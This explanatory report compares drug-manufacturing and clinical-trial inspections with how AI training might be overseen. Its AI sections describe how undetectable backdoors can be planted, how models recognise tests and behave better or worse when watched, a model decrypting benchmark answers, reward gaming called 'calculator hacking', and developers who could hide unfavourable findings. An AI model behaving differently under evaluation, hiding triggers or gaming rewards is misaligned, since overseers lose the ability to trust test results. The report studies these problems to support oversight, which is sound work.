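# Drug manufacturing and clinical-trial inspections as a model for overseeing AI training

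## What do drug inspectors check, and what would the same approach to AI mean?

Drug regulators rely on laboratory tests and trials in patients to learn what a medicine contains and what it does. They also use inspections to check how the company made it and whether the figures it submitted are true. Inspectors walk through the factory, read production records, and compare a trial's reported results with the patient notes behind them. Process-based oversight means judging a product by checking how people made and recorded it, as well as by testing the result.

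Inspectors check for compliance with two sets of rules. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the legally binding code for making, controlling and documenting medicines. American texts call it CGMP, for "current" GMP. Good clinical practice (GCP) is the code for running and recording trials in people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most cited model in arguments for stronger regulation of artificial intelligence, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Most of the proposals quoted there concern licences or approval before release. Separately, the FDA inspects how drugs are made. These inspections address a problem that AI shares: the company that makes the product also keeps the records of how it did so.

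### The companies and the regulators

A manufacturer makes a medicine, or its active ingredient, in one or more plants. Before a new medicine can go on sale, a sponsor, usually a drug company, starts and pays for trials in people. Doctors at hospitals and clinics, known as trial sites, give the medicine to patients and record what happens. Sponsors often hire a contract research organisation (CRO) to run the trial or analyse blood samples. The sponsor then submits the data to a regulator. By then several parties have handled the data, and the company that wants approval has paid for the work at each step.

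The US regulator, the FDA, keeps a catalogue of more than 4,000 manufacturing plants subject to inspection, according to *Drug Safety* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. More than half of the plants registered to supply the American market are abroad. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates inspections and the member states' national authorities carry them out, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*. The United Kingdom has its own regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

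Good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules exist to assure a medicine's identity, strength, quality and purity, so that a tablet contains the drug on the label, in the right dose and without contaminants. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* describes the rules as minimum requirements that many manufacturers exceed. The word "current" means that the minimum rises over time, so equipment that was excellent twenty years ago may no longer be good enough.

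GCP is meant to protect the people who take part in a trial and to make the results reliable. EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international text, covers a trial from planning to the final report. Under it, inspectors may examine documents, facilities and records at the trial site, the sponsor's offices or the CRO.

### From contaminated tablets to adulteration by process

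In 1902 Congress required a license for each establishment that made serums or vaccines, and in 1938 it required makers of new drugs to use "adequate" methods, facilities and controls, according to *God, Motherhood and the Flag* by FDA historian Junod (2004). Manufacturers had no official guidance on what "adequate" meant until a disaster led the government to provide it.

In December 1940 the Winthrop Chemical Company of New York shipped 410,000 tablets of sulfathiazole, a drug against bacterial infections. Time magazine reported that several days later a doctor complained the pills had made a patient dangerously drowsy, and the company's chemists found phenobarbital, a sedative, in them. Tablets from one lot contained an average of 350 milligrams of phenobarbital and no sulfathiazole, according to a history quoted in US Deadly Events' *1941 — Sulfathiazole Winthrop Poisoning*. A dose of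 100 to 150 milligrams is enough to induce sleep. Junod puts the number of people killed or injured at over 300. The number of deaths is unclear. The American Medical Association's journal counted 17 possible deaths by early April 1941, and a later reference work lists at least 82.

Winthrop did not promptly tell the FDA. At the end of March 1941, while hundreds of federal inspectors were searching the country for the tablets, the agency's commissioner said that company officials had still not satisfactorily explained why. *The 1941 Sulfathiazole Disaster and the Birth of Good Manufacturing Practices* (Swann, 1999) reports that the FDA's investigation found numerous deficiencies in the plant's controls and serious irregularities in the company's attempt at a recall. Winthrop pleaded guilty, and FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of sulfathiazole* records a fine of $15,800.

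GMP began because a factory had no dependable way to keep two white powders apart or to stop a bad batch from shipping, not because the defect was impossible to find by testing. A chemical test of a few tablets from that worst lot would have exposed the mistake. The FDA responded by requiring detailed controls over sulfathiazole production, first at Winthrop and then across the industry, and those controls became the model for all medicines.

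Inspectors still had weak legal authority. The 1938 law required makers of new drugs to describe their methods in an application, but it did much less about older drugs. Congress closed the gap in October 1962, prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children outside the United States. Thalidomide was harmful even when properly made, but the amendments that followed went well beyond drug safety. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, they required proof that a medicine works, let the FDA set manufacturing standards and ordered regular factory inspections. They also gave inspectors wider access to production and control records, according to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*.

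The most consequential change broadened the legal meaning of "adulterated." The word had applied to drugs that were filthy, contaminated or of the wrong strength. Since 1962, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* has also applied it to any drug made with methods, facilities or controls that do not conform to current good manufacturing practice. The government can therefore seize a drug if the factory did not follow the rules, even if the drug itself is perfect.

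Congress had practical reasons for this. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, the 1978 revision of the rules, reprints the debates. Representative Schenck wanted every company to meet the standards that the better manufacturers already followed. Senator Eastland expected them to give the government an easily established basis for taking legal action against a substandard firm. It is much easier to prove that a company skipped a required test than that a particular bottle of pills is dangerous.

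A federal court applied the clause this way in 1978. Consolidated Midland bought drugs in bulk and repackaged them. An FDA inspector found that its written procedures existed only in draft, that it repackaged drugs before anyone had examined them or received test results, and that packets labelled as holding 100 capsules held six. The firm argued that nobody had shown these lapses to have affected the safety of its products. In *United States of America v. Articles of Drug*, Judge Robert Carter held that all the seized lots were adulterated because of the conditions in which the firm had prepared, packed and held them. He made no finding that the colchicine tablets among them, a gout medicine, were themselves defective.

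Congress extended the idea in 2012, and a drug now counts as adulterated if the owner of the plant delays, denies or limits an inspection. A company therefore cannot protect its product by keeping inspectors out. In Europe, a comparable penalty applies to the site. A plant that receives a statement of non-compliance cannot sell its medicines in the EU. National authorities issued 17 of these statements in 2025, compared with 2,436 certificates.

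A drawback of this approach is that it can condemn good medicine. The FDA acknowledges that a drug made in violation of the rules may still meet its specifications, and the agency usually advises patients to keep taking such a drug.

FDA officials argued over whether to inspect at all. After 1962, so many companies had trouble with the new rules that one official wanted to put every drug under the certification system then used for antibiotics. His colleague Al Barnard told him he was out of his mind. Barnard thought certification did no more than any other system to ensure a perfect drug supply, and that the agency needed inspectors who stayed with an operation long enough to learn how it ran and whether the company could repeat its process consistently. Barnard won the argument. According to Junod, some of the resulting inspections lasted nearly a year, and their stated aim was to bring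 a firm into compliance or put it out of business. Gerald Vince, who coordinated the programme, later judged it the right thing to do but a bit overdone.

### How an AI model is made

The AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The developer obtains the numbers by training the model, not by writing them by hand.

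The developer first collects training data, such as text, computer code and images, then filters it and mixes it in chosen proportions. Engineers then write the code that defines the model and the training procedure. Carrying out that procedure once is called a training run. The program gives the model a piece of the data, typically a passage whose next word the model has to predict, then measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A large run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At intervals, the program saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint.

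After this first run, the model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. The developer then fine-tunes a checkpoint, which means training it further on a smaller amount of more selective material. Some of that material is example answers for the model to imitate. In another method, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During and after this training, staff or outside testers evaluate the model with examinations and try to provoke it into doing things it should not. If the results disappoint, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Eventually it picks a version to release.

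Outsiders usually have access to a model only at the end of this chain, through a website or programming interface or, at best, a copy of its parameters. They are much like people buying tablets, who cannot tell by sight, smell or touch whether the tablets will work. A laboratory can find out more than a buyer, but it can test only a sample of each batch. Expert testers of AI can likewise find out more than ordinary users, but they cannot try every input. The parameters do not include a readable list of the data used to train the model. A model may also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and a tester who does not know the trigger may never find it.

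Suppose a developer claims that it left a certain kind of data out of a new model's training, that it released the same version it tested, and that it reported every evaluation it ran. A tester can't determine whether these claims are true by questioning the model, because they are about what the developer did in the past. An inspector with access to the data, logs and checkpoints might be able to check all three.

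An inspector of AI training could at most confirm that a developer did what it said it did. Somebody else would have to judge whether the resulting model is safe to use, just as a factory's compliance with GMP would not have shown that thalidomide was safe. The AI Now Institute finds that FDA-style oversight fits particular applications of AI better than the general-purpose models underneath them, since nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might do. That is a serious difficulty for a regulator who must approve such a model, but a smaller one for an inspector who checks what data went into it. The institute itself regards clear documentation of general-purpose models, including their training data, as the minimum, but unless somebody checks that documentation, others have only the developer's word that it is accurate.

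### Carelessness and deception

An inspector may be looking for carelessness or deliberate deception, and a method that works well against carelessness can be useless against deception. The Winthrop case had elements of both. The mix-up of powders was an accident, but people who knew about it failed to tell the FDA, whatever their reasons.

Most of GMP aims to prevent accidents. For example, the rules require a second person to verify certain steps. When companies complained in the 1970s that this would hurt morale, the FDA answered that work involving human judgement is open to error and that the consequences could be grave. It defended written procedures on similar grounds, saying that experienced staff may be absent without warning and a substitute needs to know what to do. Such lapses still cause harm. GAO describes an outbreak of drug-resistant infections from contaminated eye drops,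 which the FDA began investigating in December 2022. Some patients went blind or died, and FDA inspectors found that the plant had not followed its own procedures for keeping microbes out.

All these safeguards assume that the staff want to do the work correctly and record it honestly. Requiring two signatures helps catch mistakes because two honest workers are unlikely to misread the same scale in the same way, but two dishonest workers can agree to sign a false record.

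An inspector looking for deception has to question whether the records themselves are genuine. One purpose of the FDA's inspections before it approves a new drug is to verify that the data in the application are accurate and authentic. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) reports that inspectors had increasingly found violations involving data integrity, meaning the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data. The guidance explains the value of audit trails, which are secure, time-stamped computer logs that let an inspector reconstruct who created, changed or deleted a record. These logs are useful only to the extent that the company cannot secretly alter them.

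Under the law, the regulator does not have to decide whether a violation was accidental or deliberate. A missing test result counts against the company whether someone lost it or destroyed it on purpose. The adulteration clause does not mention intent, and Judge Carter noted that the government did not have to prove conscious fraud over Consolidated Midland's false labels.

Both problems have close equivalents in AI. A careless developer may let test questions leak into the training data, which inflates the model's scores, or may release a different checkpoint from the one its testers examined. Good logs and a second reviewer would catch much of this, and the developer would be glad to know. A deceptive developer may train on data it promised to exclude, conceal a backdoor, or run an evaluation twenty times and report only the best result. Its logs might reveal none of this, because the developer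 wrote them. Evidence that inspections make drug factories more careful is therefore weak evidence that inspections would expose an AI developer that lies. Only cases in which drug companies and trial sites lied bear directly on that question.

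## Why can testing a finished product not establish its quality?

A chemist who tested a few tablets from Winthrop's worst lot would have found the sedative at once. Tests are much less likely to catch other defects, because a laboratory can test only a small part of a batch and can find only the kinds of defect its methods detect. The manufacturer also usually chooses which samples to test and which results the regulator sees. People who test AI models face versions of all three problems. They also face a problem that drug laboratories do not, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

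### Twenty vials out of ten thousand

Injected medicines must be sterile, meaning free of living microbes. To check a batch, a laboratory typically puts the contents of about 20 containers into a nutrient medium and waits to see whether anything grows.

Suppose that a fraction p of the units in a large batch is contaminated. A unit picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, so n units are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one contaminated unit is therefore

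1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the units are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 are clean and the test misses the problem. That chance is much higher when contamination is rarer.

| Share of units contaminated | Chance that a 20-unit test finds it | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
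| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |

Real tests would do worse than these figures suggest, because the figures assume that the laboratory picks units at random and never overlooks a contaminated one. FDA guidance on sterile drugs illustrates how sampling can miss contamination with the example of a 10,000-unit lot with 0.1% contamination, which has a 98% chance of passing a 20-unit test. If the lot passes, ten patients could receive a contaminated injection.

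Testing more units would help, but the test destroys every unit it is used on. In a lot of 10,000 vials, the laboratory would need to test about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten contaminated ones. (This is slightly below the figure in the table because each clean vial removed raises the share of contaminated ones among the rest.) The manufacturer would lose a quarter of the batch and still have a one-in-twenty chance of missing the contamination. Testing every vial would leave nothing to sell and still could not rule out contamination because, as the consultancy PharmaLex points out, some microbes do not grow under the test conditions.

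The United States Pharmacopeia is the official book of standards for medicines. Its chapter *71 Sterility Tests* states that the procedures are not by themselves designed to ensure that a batch is sterile. That assurance comes mainly from process validation, which is evidence that a process consistently yields product meeting its specification. For a sterile drug, this means showing that the sterilising process works every time.

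The same formula also shows how little a clean result proves. If n units all pass, the highest contamination rate p that would still produce that result one time in twenty solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. After testing a thousand clean units, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%, but after testing twenty clean vials, we can be equally confident only that it is no higher than about 14%.

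### Heparin and valsartan

A larger sample does not help if the test cannot detect the defect. In late 2007 and early 2008, patients in the United States, many of them on dialysis, had sudden severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. The reactions included dangerous falls in blood pressure. Baxter, a major supplier, recalled its product. Scientists then found a contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, in active ingredient from China.

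The contaminant is a chemically altered form of a cheap substance found in animal cartilage. It resembles heparin and also slows clotting, so adulterated heparin passed the standard laboratory test, which measured how well a sample kept blood plasma from clotting. Scientists identified the contaminant only with more discriminating methods, which the pharmacopoeia did not then require. The FDA received reports of 81 deaths involving such reactions but could not say how many the contaminant had caused.

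Somebody probably added the substance on purpose, to stretch the supply of real heparin. Someone who knows which test a buyer will run can look for a substance that passes it. Inspection had failed too, because the FDA had never visited the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient. Its staff had confused the plant with another of a similar name. A visit might not have caught the adulteration anyway, since it probably took place earlier, among the suppliers of crude heparin.

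The contamination of valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, seems to have been unintentional. In 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a new way of making the active ingredient, which was expected to give a higher yield at lower cost. In this process, traces of a solvent's breakdown product could react with another chemical to form NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. No specification for valsartan included a test for NDMA, because nobody expected to find it there, and the company sold contaminated batches for years.

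In June 2018 a customer asked about an unexplained peak in a test of valsartan for leftover solvents, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. Recalls in Europe and the United States followed within weeks. The danger to any one patient was small. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from affected batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer. But very many people take valsartan. A laboratory could have tested every tablet against the official standard without finding anything wrong.

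The FDA faulted Huahai for not working out which impurities the new process might create, a duty under the rules on change control. A competent chemist reviewing the proposed change in 2011 might have spotted the reaction, while one with only the tablets would have had to guess what to look for.

### Who picks the samples

American rules require manufacturers to take representative samples, for instance by choosing units at random, and FDA wants those samples to reflect the entire batch and the conditions under which the plant made it. But the company still chooses the samples, so if a machine jammed early in a production run, a dishonest manager could take all twenty sample vials from the hours after the repair.

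The manager could also test again. A batch with 5% of its units contaminated fails a single test 64% of the time, but it fails three independent tests in a row only 26% of the time. A company that ran up to three tests and reported only a pass, which is called testing into compliance, would pass the batch about three times out of four.

A regulator can avoid this problem by running its own tests. In February 2019, after press reports about unreliable data at generic-drug factories, the FDA announced that its laboratories had tested 323 products from around the world, more than 100 of them from India. *FDA Defends its Efforts to Ensure Generic Drug Quality* (Brennan, 2019) reports that all 323 met American quality standards. If the FDA's selection was representative, the rule of three puts the share of products that would fail those tests below about 1%. This is good evidence that grossly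 defective generics were not common in American pharmacies. It is weaker evidence about subtler problems, because the laboratories used the tests in the pharmacopoeia or in each product's application, and Huahai's valsartan had also met its official standard.

### Rare failures in AI models

Every copy of a model's parameters is identical, so an AI tester needs to sample inputs rather than copies. The same formula applies, with p as the share of conversations in which the model does something harmful and n as the number of test conversations. If 1,000 test conversations show no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles ten million conversations a day would have 30,000 failures daily.

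The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble real use, and usually they don't. Developers tend to test with prompts written or selected to be difficult. A model that fails on a tenth of those may fail on one in a thousand ordinary requests, or one in a million. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the test conversations more like real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and everything after it, and had the new model write a reply instead. Automated graders then counted the bad replies.

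One forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which better engineering might reduce. Even at the actual rate, a test of 1,000 representative replies would have had only a 30% chance of including at least one case.

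Averages also understate the risk from hostile users. A patient gets the one contaminated vial in a thousand by chance, but people who want a model to misbehave search for an input that makes it do so, and they can then reuse and share that input.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is an extreme version of the heparin problem, because the person who plants it can design it to evade the tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on past cases and is satisfied, but the firm has kept a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out tiny changes to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount, that will make the model approve it.

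One theorem concerns a tester who can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside the model. It shows that a malicious trainer can take any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and make a backdoored version of it. Without the key, nobody using a realistic amount of computing can find even one input on which the two versions differ. The backdoored version therefore does as well as the original on any ordinary test of accuracy. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as internet security already does.

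Another theorem shows that even with the complete model and its training data, no efficient program can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. This result is much stronger, but it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, including some lattice problems that cryptographers also rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, which are far from the large networks behind a chatbot. The cheating trainer runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses, so an inspector who checked only the data and the code would miss the backdoor.

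The theorems show that such backdoors are possible, but not that any developer has planted one. Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to disable it. Adding random noise to the inputs can work if the defender knows roughly how large the triggering changes are, although a trainer who expects this defence can prepare for it. Further training is less promising because signature-based backdoors can be made to survive it.

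Many attackers cannot change the training program and can only add doctored examples to the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such attackers cannot install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn, provided the defender has as many examples and full access to the model. The model has to learn the rule from the doctored examples, so the defender can learn it too by repeating the same training. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

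That is reassuring about outsiders who tamper with training data, but less so about a dishonest developer, who also controls the random numbers and can alter the parameters directly. The proof also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger working, which a tester may never find.

### Models that recognise a test

A contaminated vial is contaminated in both the laboratory and the hospital, but an AI model can pick up clues that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and several groups measured it in 2026.

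*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to tell which records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

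A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not think about it otherwise, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. But Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure facts on the web, recognised unprompted which published test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models whose parameters are public. In all six, internal activity differed measurably between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one leading model because the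 model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

The evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, so its good behaviour had depended partly on detecting signs that the situation was not real. Those features had also grown stronger during the training meant to improve the model's conduct.

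peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a simpler experiment on a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This is one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

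OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. It found a different pattern, with all six doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Some models seem to have guessed the purpose wrongly and responded to the wrong problem.

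Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers can't apply a standard correction. Developers don't always supply the information that would help. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much, or in which direction, those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

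### What testing does well

Testing is still useful. If half the units in a batch are contaminated, a 20-unit test will miss the problem about once in a million times. American rules require laboratory tests on every batch before release, however good the factory, and a routine solvent test led to the discovery of NDMA in valsartan.

AI testing also has practical advantages over drug testing. Running 3,000 conversations uses only computing time, while testing 3,000 vials destroys them. The tester can run the same prompt a hundred times, change one word and run it again, or repeat the whole set on the next version. Testing at this scale greatly reduces the sampling problem. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. For categories of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, their simulation predicted the direction of change correctly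 in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. The models also took the simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as they did real ones, presumably because the simulated conversations were mostly real.

The method depends on private records of what users have typed. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. Williams and colleagues found that a public collection of chats gave weaker but useful forecasts, so outsiders can do part of this work.

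Outside assessors need the developer's permission for deeper access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant this access through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Readers of the published results can seldom tell whether a company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

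## What does good manufacturing practice require of a factory?

GMP makes up for the limits of testing by requiring a factory to control and record how it makes each batch. Suppose a plant is about to make a million blood-pressure tablets from 50 kilograms of active ingredient and 150 kilograms of filler and other inactive materials. In the United States, it must follow part 211 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (eCFR, 1978). The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *EudraLex Volume 4*, which includes chapters on personnel, documentation, production and quality control.

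### From raw material to tablets

The drums of active ingredient go into quarantine when they arrive. Nobody may use them until the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects every material and every batch, has released them. Under section 211.84, the factory must run at least one test to confirm each ingredient's identity. It may rely on the supplier's report for purity and strength, but only if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable. Under a draft of the EU's production chapter, described in ECA Academy's *Handling of APIs and Excipients*, manufacturers would have to run regular full analyses of their own and, if the results differed from the supplier's certificate, stop accepting certificates until somebody had explained why. These checks miss adulteration that the tests can't detect, and adulterated heparin passed the standard test.

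The master production record is the recipe for the tablets. Section 211.186 requires one person to prepare it and sign it by hand, and a second person to check and sign it. The record lists every ingredient and its weight, the manufacturing instructions, and the samples to take and tests to run. It also states how much product there should be at each stage, and how far the actual amount can differ before the factory must investigate.

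For each batch, the factory makes a checked copy of the master record and fills it in. The completed batch record, covered by section 211.188, gives the dates, the machines, the lot of every ingredient, the weights, the test results and the names of the people who carried out and checked each significant step. Section 211.100 requires staff to document the work as they do it, and to record and justify any departure from the written procedure. Someone investigating a complaint can then trace the lot number on a bottle back to the drum of active ingredient.

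A weighing mistake affects every tablet, so section 211.101 requires a second person to check each weighed container and verify that its contents go into the right batch. If a machine does the weighing and adding, one person is enough.

The factory then blends the powders and presses them into tablets. Section 211.110 requires it to test samples during production, for example to check how evenly the powder is mixed, how much the tablets vary in weight and how quickly they break up in water. Where possible, the factory should base the limits for these tests on how the process has performed before. If the tablets have always averaged between 198 and 202 milligrams, an average of 205 may fall outside the limits. A tablet of that weight would not harm a patient, but the higher average is a sign that something about the process has changed.

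### Comparing expected and actual yield

Section 211.103 requires the factory to calculate its yield at the end of each major phase. The yield is the amount the factory obtained as a percentage of the amount it should have obtained in theory. A second person must verify the calculation unless a machine did it. Some loss is normal because powder sticks to equipment and the laboratory takes samples.

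Suppose this blend usually loses about 1 kilogram out of 200, and the master record sets yield limits of 97% and 101%. Suppose also that the finished tablets must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose.

| What happened | Weight of blend | Yield | Drug in each tablet, as share of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything went to plan | 199 kg | 99.5% | 100% |
| Someone added 6 kg of extra filler | 205 kg | 102.5% | 97% |
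| 12 kg of blend disappeared | 187 kg | 93.5% | 100% |
| Someone replaced 4 kg of drug with filler | 199 kg | 99.5% | 92% |

Comparing a batch's weight with the weight of its recorded ingredients can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. Suppose a worker adds extra filler, but it dilutes the drug so little that the tablets pass the laboratory test. If the ingredients in the batch record add up to 200 kilograms and the blend weighs 205, somebody either misread a scale or added something that the record does not mention. Another batch might come out 12 kilograms short, a loss of 60,000 tablets. The remaining tablets are fine, but a worker may have spilled the missing powder, stolen it, or thrown it away because it had failed a check. Under section 211.192, the factory must investigate an unexplained yield outside the limits even if it has already shipped the batch.

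The substitution passes both checks because the weight is right and the tablets are within the specification. The second person at the weighing station might have prevented it. A careful reviewer might also notice it. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) advises that a low result should raise concern even when it passes. Manufacturers have to aim for at least 100% of the labelled dose, so a result of 92% may mean somebody got the formula wrong.

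Factories do the same arithmetic with labels. If the packaging department receives 10,000 labels, finishes 9,900 bottles and returns 50 labels, 50 are missing and may be on bottles of another drug. Section 211.125 requires an investigation when the discrepancy is larger than a narrow preset limit, although a plant that examines every label for correctness can skip the count.

### Release and retained samples

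Section 211.165 requires a laboratory to confirm that each batch meets its specifications, including the identity and strength of the active ingredient, before the batch is released. The laboratory has to keep the complete data from every test, including the graphs and calculations. The quality unit then reviews the production and laboratory records together, and a batch with a page missing from its record isn't ready to ship even if it passed every test.

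In the EU, a named individual makes the final decision on each batch. The European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2013) require a Qualified Person, whose qualifications are set by law, to certify in a register that the batch meets the legal requirements. Medicines from outside the EU must generally also undergo a full analysis in a member state.

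Section 211.170 requires the factory to keep a representative sample of each batch until a year after its expiry date. The sample must be at least twice the amount needed for nearly all the required tests. The factory must also keep samples of the active ingredient. If someone later suspects an impurity that no one had thought to look for, as happened with NDMA in valsartan, a laboratory can test samples from old batches. If the company kept the right tablets, an inspector can also use them to check a result it reported.

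Since September 2026 the EU has allowed a photograph in place of a physical sample for some medicines that traders buy in one country and resell in another, according to ECA Academy's *Revised Annex 19 on Reference and Retention Samples* (2026). A photograph can show whether the packaging was correct, but it can't be used for chemical tests.

### When a test fails

Suppose the laboratory finds that the tablets contain 89.5% of the labelled dose, below the limit of 90%. The factory must investigate this out-of-specification result. FDA guidance divides the investigation into two phases.

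The laboratory first checks whether it made a mistake. The supervisor goes over the method with the analyst, checks the calculations and the instrument, and if possible examines the solutions used in the test before anyone throws them away. If the laboratory finds clear evidence of an error, it can invalidate the result, but the original figure stays in the batch record with an explanation. Otherwise, the quality unit begins a wider investigation that includes production.

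The factory may retest the sample, preferably with a different analyst, but it must set the maximum number of retests in advance so that it can't keep testing until it gets a passing result. Averaging can also hide a failure. In one of the FDA's examples, the first result is 89% and the retests are 90% and 91%. The average of 90% would pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. In another, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that they may be unreliable. The FDA wants the quality unit to see and judge every individual result.

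A factory can sometimes release a batch that has failed a test. The FDA describes a case in which the first test gives a result of 89.5% and seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigators find no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production. The process has a reliable history, and other test results agree with the retests. The quality unit might reasonably release that batch. Its decision would depend heavily on the production records, because without them it would have only conflicting test results.

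If the investigation confirms the failure, the factory should reject the batch and must find out which other batches might have the same fault. If the cause was a worn part in the tablet press, for example, the factory would need to replace the part, check what else that press had made, and change its maintenance schedule so that the next part doesn't wear out unnoticed. The FDA reads section 211.192 as implicitly requiring this corrective and preventive action. If a batch of an approved drug is already on sale, the company has three working days to alert the agency, unless it can show within that time that the result was invalid.

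### The independence of the quality unit

Rejecting a million tablets is expensive and may mean missing a delivery, so production managers have a reason to argue that 89.5% is close enough. GMP therefore gives the decision to somebody else. Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the authority to reject any ingredient, label or finished product, and the unit must approve every procedure that affects quality. The European Commission guidelines explicitly require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other.

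The quality staff work for the same senior management as the production staff, so they are not independent of the company. The guidelines make that management responsible for the quality system and for giving it enough money and staff. If a director ships a batch that the quality unit has rejected, the company breaks the law and the drug counts as adulterated, but an outsider has to discover the violation. An inspector can see that an approval is missing if the quality staff refuse to sign, but if they give in and sign, the batch record may look exactly like that of a batch they were happy to approve.

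The American rules make it harder for executives to claim they did not know about problems. Section 211.180 requires the company to notify its responsible officials in writing of recalls, inspectors' findings and investigations into complaints. FDA guidance on data integrity also warns that quality systems can break down without management's support.

### Process validation and change control

All these checks apply to one batch at a time. Process validation is meant to show that the factory can make good batches consistently, and FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) divides it into three stages.

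The first stage is process design. The manufacturer experiments, often on a small scale, to learn which variables matter. It might find that the drug mixes evenly after 15 minutes of blending but starts to separate again after 40, and set its time limits accordingly.

In the next stage, process qualification, the manufacturer shows that the building and equipment work as intended, then makes full-size batches with its normal staff, materials and procedures. It states in a written plan, in advance, what it will measure and what will count as success. It takes more samples than in routine production, and it usually can't sell the drug until this stage has succeeded.

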